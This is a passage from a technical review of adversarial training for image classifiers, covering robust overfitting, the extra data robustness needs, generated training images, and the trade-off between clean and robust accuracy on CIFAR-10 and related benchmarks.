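MART's lead over TRADES disappeared. With the extra images, MART was slightly less robust than plain training. The accuracy of one very large MART network fell from 71.08% under 20-step PGD to 60.63% under the stronger attacks, a weakness that the standard checks for gradient masking had missed.

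The gain from TRADES was smaller than early results suggested but held up better. Rice and colleagues had argued in 2020 that plain adversarial training does as well if it stops at its best checkpoint. Gowal and colleagues used early stopping for every method, and TRADES still led by about one point, several times the variation between repeated plain runs. Without extra images, however, plain training with a slightly larger budget almost closed the gap and kept more clean accuracy, so much of the benefit of TRADES in that setting may come from choosing a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. Averaging the weights of a plainly trained network gained 1.41 points, more than switching to TRADES.

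You and Lee found a larger advantage on a ResNet-18. TRADES reached 50.16% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.33% for plain PGD training, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. It stayed just ahead of their own bound, though it took 3.5 hours to train, compared with 2.64. GAT, a single-step method with its own added penalty, scored higher than TRADES under 20-step PGD, at 53.87% against 53.39%, but reached only 47.96% under AutoAttack.

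TRADES remained in use for much larger models. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues used it with β = 5 to train a CIFAR-10 network that set a record of 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. They adopted the loss from an earlier leading method, so the record does not separate the effect of TRADES on robustness from the effects of model size and training data.

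## Robust overfitting and the need for more data

The measured robustness of an adversarially trained network depends heavily on when training stops. In robust overfitting, robustness to attacks on new images peaks partway through training and then declines, while robustness on the training images keeps improving.

The robust generalization gap is the robust risk minus the average worst-case loss on the training examples. Researchers often report it as robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images, a gap of about 50 points. The gap on MNIST was small.

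A network can have a wide gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy without robust overfitting, for example if its robust test accuracy levels off instead of falling. Robust overfitting shows up only on held-out images, unlike the sudden collapse that can occur in single-step training.

Some gap between training and test loss is unavoidable when a model fits noisy data too closely. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that predict a number. Suppose label noise keeps the average squared error on new data at 0.04 or above, the model's training error is 0.01, and an attack can move its output by at most 0.05. The worst-case training loss is then at most (√0.01 + 0.05)² = 0.0225, so the gap is at least 0.04 − 0.0225 = 0.0175. Without an attack, the same argument gives a larger minimum gap of 0.03, so it doesn't explain why adversarial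 training overfits more than ordinary training.

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, also conclude that a gap is inevitable but robust overfitting is avoidable. They construct large networks with almost no adversarial training error and good robustness on new data, provided the classes are well separated relative to the perturbation budget. They do not show that training will find such networks.

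### The training curves

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4%. Clean test error fell slightly over the same period, so tracking it would not have revealed the overfitting.

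The table gives their results as accuracies at the most robust checkpoint and at the end of training. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
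| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

The ImageNet figures are less certain. Rice and colleagues continued training a published model instead of starting from scratch, and its robust accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs.

Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the decline in robust accuracy, and it made the best checkpoint worse. On SVHN, where training started at a tenth of the usual learning rate, robust accuracy began to fall before the first cut. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than a sudden change in the rate. Wider networks were more robust at their best checkpoints, but they also overfitted.

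These curves changed the comparison between training methods. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, and its released code stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the first learning rate cut. When Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 42.3% with the same architecture and test attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all recent methods. That conclusion was slightly too strong, because TRADES kept a small lead in the later comparison by Gowal, Qin and colleagues.

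### Competing explanations

One explanation is that the final weights lie in a sharp minimum, a narrow region of weight space where the training loss is low but the slightly different test loss may be high. Large updates tend to carry the weights out of such a region, while small ones let them settle there, which fits the decline at low learning rates. The explanation also fits the success of weight averaging, which gained six points in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

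However, weight averaging also mixes in earlier weights that have overfitted less, so its success does not prove that sharpness causes robust overfitting. Sharpness is also hard to define. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes how quickly the loss rises when either layer's weights change.

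A second explanation is that the network memorizes examples whose labels are effectively wrong. An attack may make a picture of a cat look slightly more like a dog, yet the network is still trained to label it "cat" with 100% confidence. In 2022 Dong and others described this mismatch as a form of label noise. The network can fit such labels only by memorizing individual images, which doesn't help on new ones. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), Wei, Guo and Wang found that overfitting was mild at a budget of 2/255 and more severe at larger budgets up to 8/255. Label noise would produce this pattern, because larger changes make the original label less accurate. But larger budgets also make the whole task harder, so the pattern is weak evidence for any one cause.

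Wei and colleagues propose a third explanation, that the network stops using features shared between classes, such as the wheels on automobiles and trucks. A network's final layer computes each class score by multiplying feature values by weights and adding up the products. For each class, Wei and colleagues averaged these products over attacked test images, then measured how similar the resulting lists were for different classes. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, similarity rose until epoch 108, when the network was most robust, and dropped substantially by the end. For one automobile that only the final network misclassified, the best checkpoint had responded to the whole car, including the wheels, while the final one responded only to the roof.

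Early in training, relying on wheels as a feature lowers the loss because wheels rule out eight of the ten classes. Later, much of the remaining loss on an automobile may come from the probability assigned to "truck". Training can reduce that probability by making the network rely less on wheels, even though the network still needs them to resist attacks toward the other eight classes.

The pattern held across several datasets, architectures and norms, but it is a correlation, and memorization could also cause networks to use shared features less. Soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, preserved the shared features and reduced overfitting. But soft labels would also correct label noise, so this result does not show which explanation is right. A better test would preserve the shared features while keeping the ordinary labels.

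### How the remedies work

Early stopping requires a set of held-out images. The trainer attacks them with PGD after each epoch and keeps the weights with the highest robust accuracy. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust test accuracy on a ResNet-18, compared with 53.3% when they chose the checkpoint using the test set.

**Weight averaging** keeps a second copy of the weights. After every update, Pan and Yao's version multiplies this copy by 0.9995 and adds 0.0005 times the current weights. The average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch. Weight changes that reverse from one update to the next cancel out in the average.

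**Adversarial weight perturbation**, which Wu and others introduced in 2020, perturbs the weights as well as the images. After PGD has altered the images, the program moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Weights in a narrow low-loss region have a high loss after this move, so training favors flatter regions. The method limits each layer's move to a small fraction of that layer's size, which avoids the rescaling problem. With a ten-step attack, the extra gradient adds about 13% to the computation.

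**Label smoothing and distillation** replace the usual label, which gives one class a probability of 1, with a soft label that spreads probability across classes. Suppose a network assigns 0.9 to "automobile" and 0.1 to "truck". With the usual label, training keeps pushing the 0.1 toward zero. If the label is also 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient is zero, and the network can keep using features that both classes share, such as wheels. In distillation, a second network, the teacher, supplies these probabilities for each attacked image. Wei and colleagues cite an improvement in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% on CIFAR-10 with soft-label methods.

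**Stronger augmentation** alters training images to make them more varied. Cutout hides a square patch, and mixup blends two images and their labels. Rice and colleagues measured 51.2% final robust accuracy with cutout and 50.9% with mixup, both lower than with early stopping. Mild settings failed to prevent overfitting, and strong ones made the images too hard to fit. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that augmentation significantly improves robustness when combined with weight averaging, probably because augmentation delays overfitting and the average therefore includes more good checkpoints.

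Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tested, only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images clearly beat early stopping alone. The combination raised robust accuracy to 59.8%.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied how many examples robust learning requires, using a model simple enough for proofs. Each input has d values and a label y of +1 or −1. The input equals yθ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every value. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. The learner does not know θ but can estimate it by multiplying each training input by its label and averaging the results. It can then use this average, w, to classify a new input x by the sign of w·x.

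In this example, d = 10,000, σ = 5, each entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the ℓ∞ budget ε is 0.5. The attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weight vector w. The last column is the standard deviation of the margin across new inputs.

| Training examples | Average clean margin | Reduction by attack | Margin under attack | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | −10,300 | 2,550 |
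| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | −800 | 1,350 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 940 |

One training example is enough for nearly perfect clean accuracy, but the attack then succeeds almost every time. With ten examples, it succeeds on less than 1% of inputs. The errors in the weights w are unrelated to the noise in a new input, so they mostly cancel out on clean inputs. But the attacker can push every input value against its weight, which makes all the errors add up.

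The difference grows with dimension. If d is 100 million and σ is 50, one example still gives the same clean accuracy, but the classifier needs about 1,000 examples to be equally robust. The number of examples this method needs is proportional to ε²√d, unless ε is very small.

No other learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every method has an expected robust error of almost one half. With so few examples, every entry of the learner's best estimate of θ is smaller than ε. An attacker can then subtract that estimate from inputs labeled +1 and add it to inputs labeled −1, so the learner cannot distinguish the two classes and can only guess. The attack uses one fixed change per class, so it also transfers between learning methods.

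How much more data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1, and each matches its class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But rounding each value to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is then enough for both standard and robust accuracy. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

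Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that reaching a given robust accuracy always took more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. They suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images might be too few for a standard network to learn robustly.

More data does not always improve clean accuracy. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved for similar models that extra data can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers before the gap narrows. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that extra data can also lower a robust model's clean accuracy.

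### Unlabeled images

Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust risk into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. The stability part needs no labels, so training can reduce it on unlabeled images.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used self-training. They trained an ordinary classifier on labeled images and used it to assign pseudo-labels to unlabeled ones, then trained a robust network on both sets with the TRADES loss. In the Gaussian model, they proved that robust self-training needs only as many true labels as ordinary learning, and that unlabeled inputs can supply the rest of the data. Wrong pseudo-labels shorten the estimate of θ but leave its direction nearly unchanged once there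 are enough inputs.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 pseudo-labeled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and excluded any close to a test image. Adversarial training with this extra data reached 62.5% robust accuracy under the paper's strongest PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without it, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. These tests predate AutoAttack, so the robust figures are probably somewhat high. Ordinary training on the same images and pseudo-labels gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra data improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training.

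On SVHN, extra images improved robustness almost as much with pseudo-labels as with true labels. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% with 73,000 labeled images. Adding 531,000 images raised it to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of 500,000. The relevance of the added images also matters, though networks still became noticeably more robust when half of them were random.

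### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with images from a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. An ordinary classifier supplied the pseudo-labels. The best network had 66.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with another targeted attack, compared with earlier records of 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with extra real images.

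It may seem odd that generated images help, because the generator learns only from data that the classifier could also use. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also covers methods that train a generator first, so in their Gaussian model generated data could not overcome a shortage of examples. The CIFAR-10 result therefore suggests that ordinary adversarial training was not using all the information in its 50,000 images.

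A generator can extract more of that information in at least two ways. It can combine what it has learned from many images into new ones, while common augmentations stay close to a single original. It also supplies fresh images, so the network has less chance to memorize each one. The pseudo-labels can be accurate because they come from an ordinary classifier, which already does well on clean images.

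Gowal and colleagues give conditions for the method to work. The classifier that assigns the labels must be accurate on realistic images, and the generator must not produce images that the classifier misclassifies. For a network with unlimited capacity, the generator only needs some chance of producing every realistic image. For a limited network, the generated images must also match the real distribution, because poor images use up capacity.

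They tested this with very crude images. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to its 5,000 training images and sampled 100,000 blurry pictures. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch was real, about as much as weight averaging or TRADES had added. Robust accuracy fell when real images made up less than half of each batch.

Generated images improve robustness more when they are more realistic. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted 6 million generated images into ten groups by how easily a robust classifier could tell them from real ones. Robust accuracy was up to 4 points higher after training on the most realistic group than after training on the least realistic.

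In 2023, Wang and others used a newer diffusion model and far more images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists the AutoAttack results of Wang and others on CIFAR-10. A wide network reached 63.35% with 1 million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million, and a much larger one reached 70.69% with 50 million. The run with 20 million images also lasted six times as many epochs, but training length probably explains little of the difference, because doubling the epochs with 1 million images added only 0.61 points. Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million images.

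Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's internal features. They gave the frozen diffusion model a slightly noisy version of each training image and recorded its activations. They then passed the classifier's features for the attacked image through a small learned transformation and added a loss term that trained the result to point in a similar direction to those activations. The trained classifier runs without the diffusion model.

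| Generated images | Network | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 20 million | Vision transformer | 66.41% | 67.68% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.31% | 72.03% |

The features helped most when there were no generated images, which suggests that the features and the images partly supply the same information. When Huang and colleagues instead took the features from a classifier trained on noisy images, accuracy with 1 million images fell to 62.62%, below the result without the added features, so learning features on noisy images does not alone explain the benefit.

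### Possible bias from synthetic data

Pan and Yao object that very large synthetic training sets can inflate robustness scores. When a set contains hundreds of millions of generated images, some may closely resemble test images. They cite a 2025 study by Pan and others on this effect.

A generator trained only on the training set can legitimately produce images that resemble test images because it has learned what such images look like, so resemblance alone does not invalidate a score. The problem is more serious if information about the test set influences the choice of generator. Gowal and colleagues, for example, compared generators partly by how close their samples came to the test images. Researchers could check the effect directly by removing the generated images nearest to the test set, retraining, and comparing the drop in robust accuracy with the drop after removing the same number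 at random. Testing the networks on newly collected photographs would also show whether the gains extend beyond the benchmark.

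## The cost in accuracy on clean inputs

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. The size of this gap is hard to find in individual papers, which mostly compare robust models with each other. *VanillaBench* therefore compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points.

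| Dataset and norm | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 87.49% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 66.61% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
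| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 73.12% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

The right baseline depends on the question. A company choosing between a robust model and the best ordinary one should look at the gap in clean accuracy between them. That gap also reflects differences in architecture, though, so comparing models with the same architecture is a better measure of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

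For 94 models in the matched comparison, there was no published result for an ordinary network of the same design, so the benchmark used a similar one. On CIFAR-100, it seems to have mistakenly used the substitute network's CIFAR-10 accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of 20.21 points, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, the benchmark's figure for the substitute on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The 14.0 from exact matches is safer, although it comes from only ten models.

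Other choices make the loss of accuracy look smaller. The ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, and newer recipes produce more accurate ordinary networks. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also trained on extra data, which would have improved an ordinary network's accuracy too.

Clean accuracy also falls further as the perturbation budget grows. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) report that the same CIFAR-10 network reached a clean accuracy of 92.20% with ordinary training and 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57% with adversarial training at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

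### A model in which the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that for some kinds of data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Their model has two classes, labeled +1 and −1, and three premises:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p, for example 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign.
- Each of d weak features equals η times the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.
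- The attacker can change every feature by 2η.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, a classifier that relies on the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature, but that feature is right only 95% of the time.

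By the theorem, a classifier with clean error at most δ has robust accuracy at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The bound comes from inputs that look the same with and without an attack. Suppose the strong feature is +1 but the weak features look like those of class −1. In clean data, such an input has label −1 and a wrong strong feature, which occurs in 5% of that class. Under attack, it has label +1 and a correct strong feature, which occurs in 95% of that class. A classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so each clean error it makes on these inputs allows at most 19 correct answers under attack. When the strong and weak features agree, each correct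 answer under attack requires 19 clean errors.

More data cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The limit would not hold if the strong feature were always right, because a classifier could then use it alone and make no errors on clean or attacked inputs. It would also not hold if the budget were well below η, because the weak features would still point toward the correct label after an attack.

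Real images seem to contain weak but useful features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found directions in CIFAR-10 images that account for a tiny share of the variation between images but still allow accurate ordinary classification. It is less clear that the strong features are inadequate. People can usually recognize an image after a change of 8/255, which suggests that the features that survive the attack are enough for most images. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because those models use fragile features that people ignore.

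### The distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that the loss of accuracy is not inherent because real classes are far enough apart. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is correct under every change smaller than r. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. This gives r = 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST and 0.094 on SVHN, after removing three duplicate or very noisy images.

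These measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Two images are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm if even one of their thousands of pixel values differs a lot, and at least one usually does. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' model overlap, because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Yet a dataset drawn from that model would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, compared with an attack budget of 0.06. So a finite set of well-separated images cannot rule out a similar overlap in the distribution they come from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion extends to the distribution only if the dataset represents it well.

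Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. Prach and Lampert prove this with an example that has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the large features, and the tiny feature equals the label times a very small number. For 1,000 training examples, they use 16 large features. An ordinary learner can get every answer right by using the tiny feature. A robust classifier has to give the correct label for each of the 65,536 combinations of large features. The training set covers at most about 1.5% of them, so the learner has to guess the rest, and its average robust accuracy is below 51%. Each additional large feature doubles the number of combinations.

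### Limited training data

The networks in Yang and colleagues' experiments were large enough to fit the training data. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of clean training images, almost as many as the 100% for an ordinary network, but only 83.51% of clean test images, compared with 93.81% for the ordinary network.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how accuracy on clean inputs can fall even when every added training example has the correct label. In a simplified version of their example, the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of two uncorrelated inputs, with true weights of 1 and 0. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit its data. Without any data on these inputs, it sets both weights to 0. After training adds the input (1, 1) with its correct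 value of 1, the learner sets both weights to 0.5.

The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second is further away. If the average square of the first input is 1 and that of the second is 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. One more example, such as (1, 0), would determine both weights and remove the error. In this account, adversarial examples hurt clean accuracy because there is too little data to determine all the weights.

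On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the labeled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a seemingly opposite trend. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, mainly on MNIST, and lowered it only as they added more images. The two results are compatible, since Chen, Min and colleagues proved for simple models that the gap can widen before it narrows. But neither experiment used more labeled images than the standard training sets contain, so they don't show whether the gap would eventually close.

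Raghunathan and colleagues tested the effect of more data by combining PGD training with the 500,000 pseudo-labeled images of Carmon and colleagues. With ten times as many images, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8% with adversarial training and from 95.2% to 96.4% with ordinary training, so the gap shrank by about 40%, from 7.9 points to 4.6. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD also rose, from 45.8% to 58.5%.

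### Redefining robust error

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the drop in clean accuracy to the training objective. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for an image and 0.7 for a slightly altered version within the perturbation budget. The usual worst-case loss trains the network to predict 0.9 for both. A model that gave the true probability for every image would therefore not minimize this loss, and training favors predictions that vary too little between similar images.

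Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's prediction on the altered image with the true probabilities for that altered image, so a model that gives the true probabilities has no error. They still assume that the most likely label stays the same within the budget, so the usual test of robust accuracy doesn't change.

Pang and colleagues could not minimize SCORE directly because the true probabilities are unknown, so they derived a bound that justifies replacing the divergence in existing methods with their squared loss. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this change, together with a cap on the loss, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES from 81.47% to 83.75% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.57%. With a million generated images and a larger network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 59.18% to 63.66%, and AutoAttack accuracy hardly changed. Those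 runs also used a low value of β, the weight on robustness in TRADES, so the new loss may not account for the whole gain. Pang and colleagues accept that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy when training data are limited.

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues concerns classification errors, so a new training loss cannot get around it. But the trade-off does depend on which label they treat as correct. In their model, the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, and the most likely label for the altered input really does change. The trade-off arises because they still count the original label as correct. In image benchmarks, by contrast, people can usually still see the original class after the attack.

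### Combining robust and ordinary classifiers

Averaging the probabilities from a robust classifier and an ordinary one can recover clean accuracy. Suppose the robust classifier has a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary one has a weight of 0.25. For a clean picture of a cat, the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.55, while the ordinary one gives "cat" 0.99. The weighted average for "cat" is about 0.59, so the mixture classifies the picture correctly.

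The mixture can also withstand an attack that completely fools the ordinary classifier. With these weights, that classifier can add at most 0.25 to a wrong class's lead over the correct one. The mixture is therefore correct whenever the robust classifier's lead for the correct class stays above 0.25/0.75, or one third, under every allowed change to the input. The method works best if the robust classifier has high confidence when it is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

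Adaptive smoothing gives the robust classifier more weight when an input appears to be under attack. MixedNUTS needs no further training and transforms the robust classifier's scores to increase the difference between its confident and hesitant answers. *VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS has the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ norm, at 4.27 points, compared with an average of 12.0. However, every prediction requires running two networks. A fair test must attack the whole mixture, including the rule that sets the weights.

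*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines the networks' weights instead, which leaves a single network of normal size. It trains one network on clean images and another of the same design on attacked images, and keeps a running average of their weights. After 75 of the 120 epochs, it begins copying this average back into both networks at regular intervals to keep them from drifting too far apart. The extra network adds about 13% to the computation of training with a ten-step attack.

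| Dataset and network | Adversarial training: clean | AutoAttack | Merged: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 44.37% | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.32% | 46.11% | 91.03% | 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10% | 23.87% | 62.97% | 23.96% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.02% | 34.96% | 65.48% | 35.88% |

These gains look large on CIFAR-10, but the comparison methods seem weak. Compared with PGD with weight averaging in Pan and Yao's benchmark, the merged ResNet-18 has nearly seven points more clean accuracy but more than four points less robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report 32.70% AutoAttack accuracy for SCORE on a ResNet-18, far below the 49% or more that Pang and colleagues obtained. On ImageNet, the improvement is only about 1.5 points of clean accuracy and one point of robust accuracy.

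### Weaker attacks near the decision boundary

*Robust Alignment* looks for training images that don't need a full-strength attack. It defines boundary images as those a CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack using less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Reducing the perturbation on these images during training, to a tenth of the budget or to zero, had almost no effect on robust accuracy, and reducing it to a tenth improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

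The paper attributes this to a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in the network's internal representation. A simpler explanation is that the network is unlikely to become robust at the full budget on images it can barely classify, so attacking them at full strength only distorts the decision boundary.

The resulting method uses a small, fixed perturbation for boundary images and adds a consistency term. For each image, it makes two augmented copies, attacks both and blends the results. The consistency term trains the network to match its prediction on this blend to the blend of its predictions on the two unattacked copies.

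On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the method had 83.69% accuracy on clean inputs and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for PGD training. Adding it to ReBAT, a stronger existing method, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. The gains on CIFAR-100 were similar or smaller. Improving both measures at once is useful, but a normally trained ResNet-18 has about 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the gap in clean accuracy remains.

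### Which explanation fits which dataset

On MNIST, adversarial training has little effect on clean accuracy at small budgets. At a budget of 0.1, Tsipras and colleagues measured 99.36% clean accuracy with adversarial training and 99.31% without it. At 0.3, clean accuracy with adversarial training fell to 97.37%.

On SVHN, much of the cost seems to come from poor generalization. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. Without any extra data, this raised one robust training method's clean accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 51.39% to 55.22%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. The gap in clean accuracy between the two methods was 3.5 points without dropout and 1.5 points with it.

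Limited data is the best-supported explanation for the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, because adding images reduces the drop and improves robustness at the same time. The most robust model in VanillaBench has 93.6% clean accuracy, higher than that of the ordinary network that Tsipras and colleagues trained in 2018. Some of the drop might remain even with unlimited data, because CIFAR-10 contains weak predictive features and some images may be impossible to classify without them.

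CIFAR-100 has the largest gap and only 500 training images per class, a tenth of the number in CIFAR-10. This fits the same explanation, and Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust performance on CIFAR-100 too. But it also has finer distinctions between classes, which may depend more on weak features, and the available results do not separate the two effects.

The evidence for ImageNet is the least conclusive. Yang and colleagues tested only a restricted version that merges related classes into broad groups such as "dog" and "insect", with a budget about a third of the usual one. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.33%. This result is weak evidence about the 8.5-point gap on the full dataset, because merging the classes removes distinctions such as those between dog breeds, where weak features could matter most. A more direct test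 would be to train robust and ordinary networks of the same design on ever larger sets of images. The gap should keep shrinking toward zero if limited data is the cause, and level off if the trade-off is inherent.

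## Model design, scale and the predicted ceiling

A network that must label an image correctly under every allowed change has a harder function to fit than one that must label only the original image. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks could fail to learn anything useful from PGD examples, while larger ones became more robust. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained each of four architectures 60 times on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds. For each architecture, they counted the training images that no run learned to classify robustly. The count out of 50,000 was 8,979 for the compact MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10.

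Most of these failures therefore come from the network, not from bad images. However, the number of images that every run learned was also lower for the largest network than for the smallest (16,397 against 19,385). Results for many more images varied from run to run with the largest network.

### The law of robustness

The law of robustness is a theorem about how many parameters, or weights, a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function can amplify a change in its input. A classifier with a small L is robust wherever its top score has a clear lead. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, leaving out constants and logarithms, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples of d values each must have

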